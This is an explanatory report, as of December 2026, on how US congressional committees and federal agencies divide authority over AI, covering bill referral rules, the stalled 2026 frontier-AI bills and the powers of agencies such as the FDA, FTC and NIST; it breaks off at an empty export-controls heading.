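# Who has authority over AI in Washington: overlapping congressional committees and federal agencies, and the case for a central body

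## How committees and agencies come to have authority over a technology

The United States federal government has no department, regulator or congressional committee dedicated to artificial intelligence (AI). Many existing bodies handle it instead, mostly using powers that Congress granted for other purposes, and none is in charge of all of it. As of early December 2026, Democrats, who will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, are debating whether to create a committee on AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would set up a new AI regulator inside the Commerce Department.

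An agency gets its authority over a technology from a statute, a law passed by Congress, while a committee gets its authority from the rules of its chamber, the House of Representatives or the Senate.

### What an agency may do

Federal agencies belong to the executive branch and carry out the laws that Congress makes. Adler's law review article *The Delegation Doctrine* quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it power. Adler adds that this is especially true of regulations that bind private conduct.

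*Can Agencies Take Actions That They Are Not Expressly Authorized by Statute* (2016), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives two exceptions to this principle. Agencies may let people use federal land under a revocable license, and may sign contracts for their own supplies, without express permission in a statute. Long practice supports the first, and courts have treated the second as implicit in an agency's duties. But both exceptions concern the government's own property and purchases, which is very different from ordering a private company to hand over an AI model for testing.

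Much therefore depends on what Congress meant each statute to cover, and it has seldom written statutes about a technology. It has passed laws about products such as drugs and aircraft, industries such as banking, and harms such as fraud or discrimination, whoever commits them and by whatever means. An agency with power over one of these keeps that power when AI is involved. For example, a medical device that contains a neural network is still regulated as a medical device, but the agency that regulates it gains no authority over neural networks as such.

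### What an executive order can add

A president who does not want to wait for Congress can issue an executive order, a written directive to the executive branch. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), an order has legal effect only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on power that Congress has delegated. In April 2020, for instance, President Trump ordered the Secretary of Agriculture to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic. That order drew on the Defense Production Act, in which Congress had authorized the president to allocate materials and services for national defense.

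The standard example of an order without such support is President Truman's 1952 order directing the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional, and Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied the test that courts still use. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. An order requiring AI developers to obtain a license would probably fall in the middle category, unless its drafters could tie it to an existing statute.

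A president's order can fail in court even when it cites a statute. President Trump imposed tariffs under an emergency-powers law, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law's language about regulating importation did not authorize any tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, shows how far an order on AI can go within these limits. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to assess the hacking abilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, that part of the order cannot be read as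 authorizing a mandatory license. Another clause leaves every agency's existing legal authority unchanged. For enforcement, the order relies on older criminal statutes. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize identity fraud, computer hacking and wire fraud cases in which someone used AI to break into a computer.

A later president can also generally revoke an order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some tasks in the June order resemble those in President Biden's AI order of October 2023, which Trump rescinded on his first day back in office in January 2025. It also notes that the June order provides no funding. The Treasury Department is to lead a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities but had not specifically requested funds for one in the coming budget year.

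### How a bill reaches a committee

Anything more durable than an order requires a statute, and a statute usually starts in a committee. Standing committees do most of the work. They are permanent, and each chamber's rules list them with the subjects they cover. A chamber can also pass a resolution creating a select committee for one particular matter. According to Oleszek (2021), in *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*, most Senate select committees are temporary and have no power over bills. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence is an exception, because the 1976 resolution that created it gave it jurisdiction over the intelligence agencies. A joint committee has members from both chambers and usually studies or advises. The Joint Committee on Taxation, for example, estimates what tax bills would cost or raise.

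House Rule X lists the subjects each committee handles. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral* traces most of the list to precedents of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, which Congress codified in 1946, and finds that omissions and overlaps remain despite several revisions. On trade, for example, Energy and Commerce has "foreign commerce generally", Foreign Affairs has international economic policy, and Ways and Means has reciprocal trade agreements. The Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes a committee chairman on why such boundaries rarely move: "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs."

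When a member introduces a bill, the Speaker of the House assigns it to a committee, a step called referral. In practice the House Parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, makes this decision for the Speaker. The Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House* describes how the rules have changed. Before 1975 they provided no formal way to send one bill to several committees. The House then allowed multiple referral, which soon became common because language that falls within a committee's subjects is enough to trigger a referral to it. In 1983 Speaker O'Neill began naming one "primary" committee for each such bill, and the rules have required a primary committee since 1995. The primary committee is the one with jurisdiction over the bill's main subject. Each committee receives the whole bill but may act only on the parts within its jurisdiction.

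Committees also gain authority through past referrals. Once the House has sent a bill to a committee, it tends to send later bills of the same type there, even if the first referral was an uncorrected mistake. Amendments to an enacted law presumably belong to the committee where the law began. A committee therefore has good reason to claim the first bills on a new technology, before another committee has a precedent.

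The Senate, by contrast, refers a bill to a single committee. Under Rule XVII, this is the committee with jurisdiction over the bill's predominant subject, usually the one that takes up the most text. A bill with tax provisions, however, goes to the Finance Committee no matter how short those provisions are. Oleszek describes referral to more than one committee as rare. It ordinarily requires unanimous consent. Since 1977 the majority and minority leaders have also been able to propose it by joint motion, but as of 2021 they had apparently never done so.

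Suppose a member of each chamber introduces the same AI bill. It requires AI companies to disclose risks to consumers, makes misusing a model a crime, and puts a small tax on data centers to pay for enforcement. In the House, the bill would go to Energy and Commerce for the consumer provisions, Judiciary for the crime, and Ways and Means for the tax, with one of them as the primary committee. In the Senate, the whole bill would go to Finance because of the tax, even though the tax might take up only half a page. Without the tax, it would go to the committee with jurisdiction over most of the text. Drafters know this and can to some extent choose the committee by how they write the bill.

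### What a committee can do with a subject

Committees have powers beyond receiving bills. Authorizing committees write the laws that create agencies and programs and define what they may do. An appropriations committee in each chamber decides how much money those agencies and programs get each year. Committees also have oversight power, which lets them hold hearings and investigate how existing laws are working.

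The Congressional Research Service uses roads as an example of how House committees divide authority over a single subject. The Transportation and Infrastructure Committee handles road construction, Appropriations handles annual funding, and Ways and Means can claim jurisdiction when general tax revenue pays for highways. Energy and Commerce handles car safety, as a matter of consumer protection.

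Oversight is the broadest source of committee authority over a technology, and it requires no bill. House rules direct every standing committee to review the laws within its subjects, and some committees interpret that duty more broadly than others. In the first week of December 2026, members of Congress criticized Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, at what Hashim and colleagues call "a series of hearings".

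The power to write law is much easier to block. A bill normally moves forward only after a committee has met, voted on it and reported it, meaning sent it back to the full chamber with a recommendation. The chair sets the committee's agenda and can block a bill by leaving it off the schedule until the two-year Congress ends, when the bill dies.

Members can get around this, but not easily. In the House, a majority (218 members) can pull a bill out of committee by signing a petition. Senators can force their committee to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Rules Affecting Committees* calls this "a rarely used device", but says the possibility of it may encourage chairs to schedule meetings that other members want. Referring a bill to several committees increases the number of chairs whose cooperation it may need. The chair of the primary committee matters most, because the Speaker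 rarely sets that committee a deadline. The Speaker usually sets one for the other committees, but only after the primary committee has reported.

### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

The usual vocabulary for divided authority comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015) defines the three words in its title. A fourth word, "gap", is needed for when nobody has authority.

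| Term | Meaning | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | More than one agency works in the same broad area | Executive Order 14409 divides work on AI and cybersecurity among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Homeland Security and several others |
| Overlap | Agencies have similar goals, do similar things or deal with the same parties | The FBI and the Federal Trade Commission both work against consumer scams, including those that use AI-cloned voices |
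| Duplication | Two or more agencies do the same thing for or to the same parties | Two agencies run the same hacking tests on the same model |
| Gap | No agency has legal power to act | No federal statute requires developers to have a frontier model tested before release |

GAO wrote its definitions for programs that serve beneficiaries, so they must be broadened slightly to cover regulators and the companies they regulate, and slightly more to cover committees. GAO also calls a divided field "fragmented" only where there is room to improve the service, so the word implies criticism. In this report, "fragmented" means only that a field is divided.

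GAO places fragmentation, overlap and duplication on a continuum because the first two can be early signs of the third, though they are not always faults. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) repeats a long-standing caution that a large or complex task may need several agencies, and that problems arise when nobody manages how the work is divided. For example, thirteen agencies have overlapping efforts against scams, but there is no national strategy, and the agencies do not collaborate on collecting and reporting data about how common scams are.

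Telling overlap from duplication takes detailed knowledge of what each agency does. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, had agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their major new models before and after release. The June order then gave the NSA a leading part in a benchmark for models' hacking abilities. The two agencies duplicate each other's work if they test the same model for the same abilities, but at most overlap if one tests for hacking and the other for something else. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which is happening because the NSA's benchmark is classified.

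The gap also needs careful wording, because the government has acted without waiting for legislation. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. On September 29, the White House announced a further order and an agreement with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Two weeks later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system, under a framework that the government had not published. One of the three bills now under discussion would require approval before release, which Hashim and colleagues think would put the administration's current approach into law. The government can evidently get developers to do a good deal without a licensing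 statute, but it is much less clear what it could do to a developer that refused.

A technology used across many industries tends to produce fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps in authority, even if no one makes a mistake. Authority is fragmented from the start because each agency encounters the technology in the products or harms it already polices, and each committee encounters it in the subjects it already covers. Authority overlaps where those subjects meet. For example, a chatbot that gives bad financial advice concerns both a banking regulator and a consumer protection agency. Duplication becomes likely once several agencies need the same expertise and each builds its own. The gap is in authority over the technology itself before it becomes a product or causes harm, such as a new model's general ability to find flaws in software.

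The federal government split responsibility for other technologies among agencies before it did so for AI. In 2019 GAO reported that federal research on quantum computing and on synthetic biology was fragmented, and in 2021 it added the oversight of meat grown from cells to its list of problem areas.

Agencies can reduce some of this overlap by agreement or on a president's orders, but they cannot close a gap in the law. That takes legislation, and Congress has been slower than the agencies to act on GAO's advice. By March 2026, agencies had fully carried out 1,475 of the 2,003 recommendations GAO had made to them since 2011 on duplication and cost savings. Congress had fully carried out 63 of 145. These figures cover every subject from Medicare to shipbuilding, and GAO's recommendations to Congress may be harder to carry out. But a bill to create an AI regulator would have to pass through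 the same committees that now divide authority over AI.

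## Which congressional committees claim AI

Neither chamber's list of committee subjects mentions artificial intelligence, so committees claim it through older subjects, such as interstate commerce or military research, or through the agencies they oversee. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, listed fifteen committees with such claims in a May 2026 guide for congressional staff. The guide leaves out three others with good claims: the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), and the House committees on Oversight and Financial Services.

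### The committee map

The main claims in the Senate are as follows, with each committee's subjects in paraphrase.

| Senate committee | Subjects that reach AI | Agencies it oversees | Example of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Interstate commerce, science and technology policy | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), White House science office | September 2025 hearing with the head of the White House science office |
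| Judiciary | Courts, civil liberties, patents and copyright, antitrust | Justice Department | September 2025 hearing on harm from AI chatbots |
| Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Homeland security, the running of the government itself | Department of Homeland Security, federal personnel office | PREPARED for AI Act, on federal purchases of AI (2024) |
| Armed Services | Common defense, military research | Defense Department | Annual defense bill |
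| Intelligence | Intelligence activities of all agencies | NSA, CIA | Intelligence act for fiscal 2025, which set up an AI Security Center in the NSA |
| Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Banking, export controls | Bank regulators, Bureau of Industry and Security | Bill to let financial firms test AI under relaxed rules |
| HELP | Public health, education, labor | Labor and Education departments, health agencies | October 2025 hearing on AI for patients, workers and children |

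The House divides the field differently.

| House committee | Subjects that reach AI | Agencies it oversees | Example of AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce | Interstate and foreign commerce, consumer protection, energy, health | Commerce and Energy departments, FTC | July 2026 session on 29 bills, some about AI data centers |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Nondefense research, technical standards | NIST, National Science Foundation, White House science office | June 2026 session on ten AI bills |
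| Judiciary | Courts, patents and copyright, antitrust | Justice Department | September 2025 hearing on a national AI strategy |
| Oversight and Government Reform | Management of government, federal purchasing | All agencies | June 2025 hearing on AI in the federal government |
| Homeland Security | Homeland security policy | Department of Homeland Security | December 2025 hearing on AI and cybersecurity |
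| Armed Services | Common defense, military research | Defense Department | Annual defense bill |
| Financial Services | Banking, securities, insurance | Bank and securities regulators | Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act (2025) |
| Foreign Affairs | Foreign policy, export controls | State Department, Bureau of Industry and Security | AI OVERWATCH Act, on exports of AI chips (2025) |

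The mismatch between the chambers is easiest to see in the Commerce Department. NIST, its standards institute, answers to the Commerce Committee in the Senate but to the Science Committee in the House. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports of AI chips, answers to Banking in the Senate and Foreign Affairs in the House. The House Energy and Commerce Committee oversees the department as a whole. The secretary of commerce can expect questions about AI from at least five committees, not counting those that set the department's budget. The executive order of June 2026 on models' hacking abilities brings in six more, because it gives work to the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security. The NSA comes under the Intelligence and Armed Services committees of both chambers, and Homeland Security has its own committee in each.

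Different committees also take up the same question, such as whether AI rules should be set nationally or by the states. On September 10, 2025, the Senate Commerce Committee heard from Michael Kratsios, the White House science director. That day its chair, Ted Cruz, released a "light-touch" plan for AI that could override state regulations, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Eight days later, a House Judiciary subcommittee held its own hearing on national versus state rules, with the transcript published as *AI at a Crossroads* (2026). Both committees had a reasonable claim, because state AI laws affect interstate commerce and also raise questions about courts and copyright.

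Committees vary in their power to act on their claims. The chair of Senate Homeland Security can subpoena documents and witnesses without the consent of the ranking member, the committee's senior member from the minority party. The Future of Life Institute notes that Cruz has sought the same power at Commerce. Members of the minority mostly have to rely on requests for information. In August 2026, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat who sits on both Intelligence and Armed Services, led four colleagues in a letter demanding to know how the administration judges a new model's national security risk. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) calls the administration's oversight chaotic and opaque.

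### Attempts to work across committees

Party leaders have tried several times to get committees to work together on AI without changing their jurisdictions. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed meetings called AI Insight Forums, where senators from any committee could hear from company heads, researchers and advocates. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), who had objected at the time, call the decision to meet in private "a consequential mistake".

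The forums led to a roadmap in May 2024 from two Democratic and two Republican senators, including Schumer. The senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years to develop AI and put safeguards around it, Jalonick (2024) reported. But they left it to the existing committees to draft laws.

The House set up an AI task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. Its December 2024 report made 89 recommendations. A year later, House Democrats formed their own commission, with Lieu as one of three co-chairs. They also gave seats to Frank Pallone and Zoe Lofgren because they were the senior Democrats on the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, respectively, according to Route Fifty's *New House commission to scrutinize AI's impact on the economy* (2025). This was a sensible way to involve the committees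 that would have to pass any bill, but the commission was a step back from the task force because it had no Republicans.

None of these efforts led to a general AI law. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The act does not regulate how AI models are developed.

Even a modest proposal with support in both chambers has had to start over in Congress. It would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. Senate Commerce and House Science each approved a version when the unit was still called the AI Safety Institute, but neither became law. Four senators reintroduced the Senate version in early 2026, according to the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill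 to Accelerate AI Innovation* (2026). House Science took up a new version in June.

### The frontier-AI bills of 2026

On March 20, 2026, the White House released a framework for AI legislation. Speaker Mike Johnson, Majority Leader Steve Scalise and the chairs of the House Energy and Commerce, Judiciary, and Science committees promised to act on it in a statement that the House Judiciary Committee (2026) published. By August no such framework had made it out of committee, according to The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026).

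The most developed bill came from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In early June they released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call described as focused on model safety and effects on workers. It covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, these companies would have to disclose catastrophic risks, publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model and report accidents to CAISI. In return, the draft would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years.

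The House Democratic commission criticized the draft on the day of its release, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The AFL-CIO, the ACLU and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed the preemption clause. Scalise supported preemption but said he would look to Energy and Commerce and its chair, Brett Guthrie, rather than to Obernolte for AI legislation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

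The sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, describes the bill as part of the same framework. The House referred it to Energy and Commerce, and additionally to Science. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action in early September. The bill's official description refers to frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", which closely matches the jurisdiction of Energy and Commerce. Drafters also use that phrase for constitutional reasons, so it may not have been meant to steer the bill there.

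Some bills go to more than two committees. The House sent a bill for a national commission on robotics, which Obernolte had introduced in February, to four: Science, Energy and Commerce, Foreign Affairs, and Education and Workforce, according to congress.wiki's *National Commission on Robotics Act* (2026). That bill covered many subjects but would have required little of anyone.

The FRONTIER Act stalled in its main committee. On September 1 Trahan urged Energy and Commerce to take it up, calling the existing federal approach to frontier AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). On September 16 Guthrie declined to say when the committee would vote on the bill and said the vote might not come until the following year. *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026) quotes him as saying "I'm not saying nothing will happen",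 which is milder than some later accounts, in which he said the bill would no longer advance. In practice the difference was small, because a bill not passed by January dies with this Congress.

Committees did approve narrower bills. House Science took up ten in June, on subjects such as access to federal data and worker training, along with the one on CAISI. All ten had sponsors from both parties, and the committee's Republican chair said CAISI should perhaps get even more money than the proposed amendments would provide (Babin, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). Energy and Commerce met on July 20 to consider 29 bills, including the Ratepayer Protection Act and others about the power grid (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Chairman Guthrie Announces Full Committee Markup of 29 Bills*, 2026).

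Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That week, a bill to protect residents from data center costs came up for a vote in the House while AI regulation stalled (St. George, 2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*).

In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune was working with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Cruz on a bill that built on one Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. In mid-September, Thune called the new bill the "right approach" but was unsure it would gain traction (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Two weeks later, the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck session, between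 the November election and the new Congress (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Other bills would give the work to other departments. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test advanced AI for risks that include loss of control. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote in September. Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran would require powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Each choice of department strengthens a different committee's claim. For example, a sponsor who picks the Energy Department for its laboratories also gives the Senate's energy committee a reason to ask for the bill.

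A revised outline of the FRONTIER Act and a rival outline called the SAFE AI Act both appeared in November. The FRONTIER Act outline would require outside evaluations for developers with more than $5 billion in annual revenue. Neither bill had reached a floor vote by November 27, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026).

### The defense bill as a way round

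AI provisions have had a better chance in the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members try to attach proposals that cannot get their own floor time. The Armed Services committees write the bill and a small group of members negotiates the final text, so an addition may never need a vote in the committee that would normally handle it. That committee's chair can still object, and negotiators usually listen.

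The defense authorization act for fiscal 2025 required human action in any decision to use nuclear weapons and directed the Defense Department to plan an expansion of its AI workforce, according to the Future of Life Institute. The intelligence act that created the NSA's AI Security Center became law in the same package. These provisions were close to the usual work of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, and they placed few requirements on private developers.

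More controversial additions have done worse. In 2025 the Senate's version of the defense bill included the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Negotiators dropped the provision from the final text. House Republican leaders tried to use the same bill to preempt state AI laws, but gave up after members of both parties objected.

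Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act and are trying again this year. They want the new defense bill to include tighter limits on chip exports, Faisal reports. As of December 3, lawmakers were still seeking the president's approval for stricter controls, according to *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (The Washington Sun, December 2026). Adding a measure to the defense bill can get it past a slow committee, but the president still has to sign the bill.

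### Turf or substance

According to Faisal's summary, the *New York Times* reported in late November that efforts to regulate AI were gaining momentum but faced slow legislative procedure and turf battles between committees. Faisal adds that rivalry among committee leaders over who runs the process and who gets the credit can hold up a bill before its first hearing. Faisal goes further than the cited reporting and blames the lack of a law on turf fights, "not policy," but a few paragraphs later lists disagreements over testing and preemption.

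The bill by Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz stalled even though it belonged to a single committee with a willing chair, which suggests that disputes over committee jurisdiction are not the main obstacle. Cruz chairs that committee and helped write the bill, and Thune controls the Senate's schedule. The reason Cruz gave Everett and Gold was that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill".

One committee in each chamber has a clear claim to the CAISI proposal, and both committees have approved versions of it. It still has not become law, so here too the obstacle is something other than a fight between committees, perhaps only a shortage of floor time.

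The FRONTIER Act is a less clear case of a turf dispute. It went to two committees, but there is no sign that Science delayed it, since Obernolte chairs that committee's research subcommittee. The delay came from Energy and Commerce. Guthrie may have wanted the committee to write its own bill. Scalise's remark in June that AI legislation should come from Energy and Commerce fits that explanation, and is the best evidence of a turf dispute in the bill's record. But the bill was also large and neither party had united behind it, which gave Guthrie an ordinary reason to wait.

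The disagreements over substance are much better documented. Scalise and other Republican leaders want preemption, while many Democrats and some conservatives do not. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Senate Commerce, told colleagues she would oppose it if the federal standard replacing state laws was too weak. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That vote and the defense bill episode are especially useful evidence because preemption failed both times even though it could bypass the usual committees.

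Sponsors therefore have trouble satisfying both parties. They lose the support of Democrats and their allies in the unions and civil liberties groups if a bill includes preemption, but without it Republican leaders would have to accept new rules for AI companies and get little that they want in return.

Members also disagree about whether testing should be mandatory and whether Congress should regulate AI at all, and merging committees would not settle either question. Cantwell asked in September for "independent testing and real safeguards", while the Republican senator Thom Tillis wanted industry to set rules first and Congress to then write some of them into law. Roll Call reported that Johnson doubted Congress needed to act and said AI companies "can self-regulate". Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for immediate action by Congress. NPR's *Congress is under pressure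 to act on AI* (2026) concluded that members had no consensus on whether regulation was their job.

The task force's leaders, Obernolte and Lieu, illustrate the problem. They spent most of 2024 working on AI together, outside the committee system, and signed a joint report. In June 2026 Obernolte released a bill, and Lieu's commission rejected it the same day. Lieu agreed that regulation was urgent but said "you have to build a consensus".

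The president's opposition adds a higher barrier. In September Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. By November he had softened his tone, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). Later that month he opposed "any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

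Divided jurisdiction still matters because it gives several chairs the power to delay bills and encourages members to write competing bills around the agencies their own committees oversee. But these problems affect bills that already lack support. In the 2026 record, it is hard to find a frontier-AI bill that had enough votes to pass and failed because two committees both claimed it. Such a bill could still have failed without the reason becoming public, since chairs seldom announce that they are protecting their jurisdiction.

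The change of majority in January will affect who leads the committees more than which issues each committee controls. Pallone is expected to take over Energy and Commerce from Guthrie, which would give a leading member of the Democratic commission control of the committee where the FRONTIER Act stalled. Some senators also want new committees. The Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) has released a letter suggesting a select committee. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, has proposed a joint one. Hickenlooper's letter says Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats. With 56, they would still need four Republicans to end debate on most bills and eleven to override a veto.

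## Which federal agencies hold power over AI, and what each can compel

Most federal agencies have published an AI policy, but far fewer can make an AI company do anything. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medical product off the market until its maker shows that it works safely. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can generally act only after a company does something deceptive or unfair. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes widely used guidance on managing AI risks, but it cannot order private companies to follow it.

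### The agency map

| Agency | Main statute | What it can compel | AI action in 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (1938) | Review before sale, recalls | January 2026 guidance leaving more medical advice software unregulated |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act (1966) | Recalls, fines | 2025 investigation of Waymo robotaxis that passed stopped school buses |
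| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and bank regulators | Equal Credit Opportunity Act (1974), banking laws | Inspections, orders, fines | CFPB's November 2025 proposal to narrow its lending discrimination rule |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Communications Act (1934), Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) | Radio licenses, fines | December 2025 presidential request to consider a disclosure standard for AI models |
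| FTC | FTC Act (1914) | Answers to questions, orders to stop a practice, some fines | September 2025 demands for information from seven chatbot companies |
| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Civil Rights Act (1964), Americans with Disabilities Act (1990) | Evidence from employers, damages through lawsuits | Removal of its AI hiring guidance in January 2025 |
| Justice Department | Criminal, antitrust and civil rights laws | Criminal penalties, court orders | January 2026 task force to challenge state AI laws |
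| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Export Control Reform Act (2018) | Export licenses, fines | June 2026 license requirement for two Anthropic models |
| NIST | National AI Initiative Act (2020) | Nothing from private companies | Voluntary testing of frontier models |
| Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | AI in Government Act (2020) | Compliance by other agencies | April 2025 memoranda on using and buying AI |
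| Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act (1976) | Nothing from private companies | Work on the July 2025 AI Action Plan |

### Regulators of products and services

The FDA has the strongest power over ordinary AI products because it can block a product before it is sold. Software can count as a medical device, and most new devices that pose more than a low risk need the agency's permission. A moderately risky device can usually be cleared if its maker shows that it is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The riskiest devices need full approval, which normally requires clinical evidence. By 2025, the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI.

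In 2016 Congress limited the FDA's power by exempting some software that advises doctors, as long as the doctor can check the basis for the advice. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images. In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption more broadly, so some AI products no longer face its review even though the statute has not changed.

Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a safety defect. It opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025 after a robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus. Waymo filed a recall in December, which for a driverless car can mean just a software update. NHTSA can get a dangerous driving system changed, but usually only after the system has been on the road.

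Financial regulators can inspect a company without waiting for a complaint. Bank examiners review the models that banks rely on, and a 1962 law lets them examine some companies that provide services to banks. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons, even if the lender's model is too complicated to explain.

The FCC has the weakest claim to authority over AI of the four agencies. It regulates communications by wire and radio, and most AI companies only use those networks. In 2024 it ruled that AI-cloned voices count as "artificial" under the 1991 law that restricts robocalls. It then fined a political consultant $6 million over calls that imitated President Biden. The ruling gave the agency power over how people use cloned voices in phone calls, but not over the companies that build the cloning models.

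### Enforcers of general law

The FTC reaches more of the AI industry than any product regulator because the FTC Act covers unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. It can order a company to stop a practice, and it has made some companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. But it usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, because fines generally require a violation of an existing order or a specific rule.

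The FTC can also demand information from companies that it does not suspect of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to order Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI, Snap, xAI, Instagram and Character Technologies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions to children. It could in principle demand information from frontier developers about other risks, but it could not use such a demand to stop them from releasing a model.

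The EEOC investigates complaints against employers and can sue private ones. It cannot license a hiring tool or fine its maker. Its reach over AI depends heavily on how it treats disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. An algorithm can have this effect even if nobody designed it to discriminate. President Trump told agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority, and the EEOC began closing complaints based on disparate impact. Workers can still sue because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. The CFPB went further in November 2025, proposing to remove disparate impact from its lending rule.

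The Justice Department has the widest range of penalties, but it can act only where there is a crime, a contract or a violation of some other law. Executive Order 14409 gave it a role against AI-assisted hacking. An earlier order, from December 2025, directed it to challenge state AI laws in court. The same order told the FTC to explain how the FTC Act might override some state laws, and asked the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would also override some state laws.

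The law firm DWT (2025) describes the December order as an attempt to preempt or penalize burdensome state regulation and expects states to challenge any concrete steps. The FTC and the FCC would each have to base any power to override state law on a statute that Congress wrote decades ago, without AI models in mind.

### Export controls

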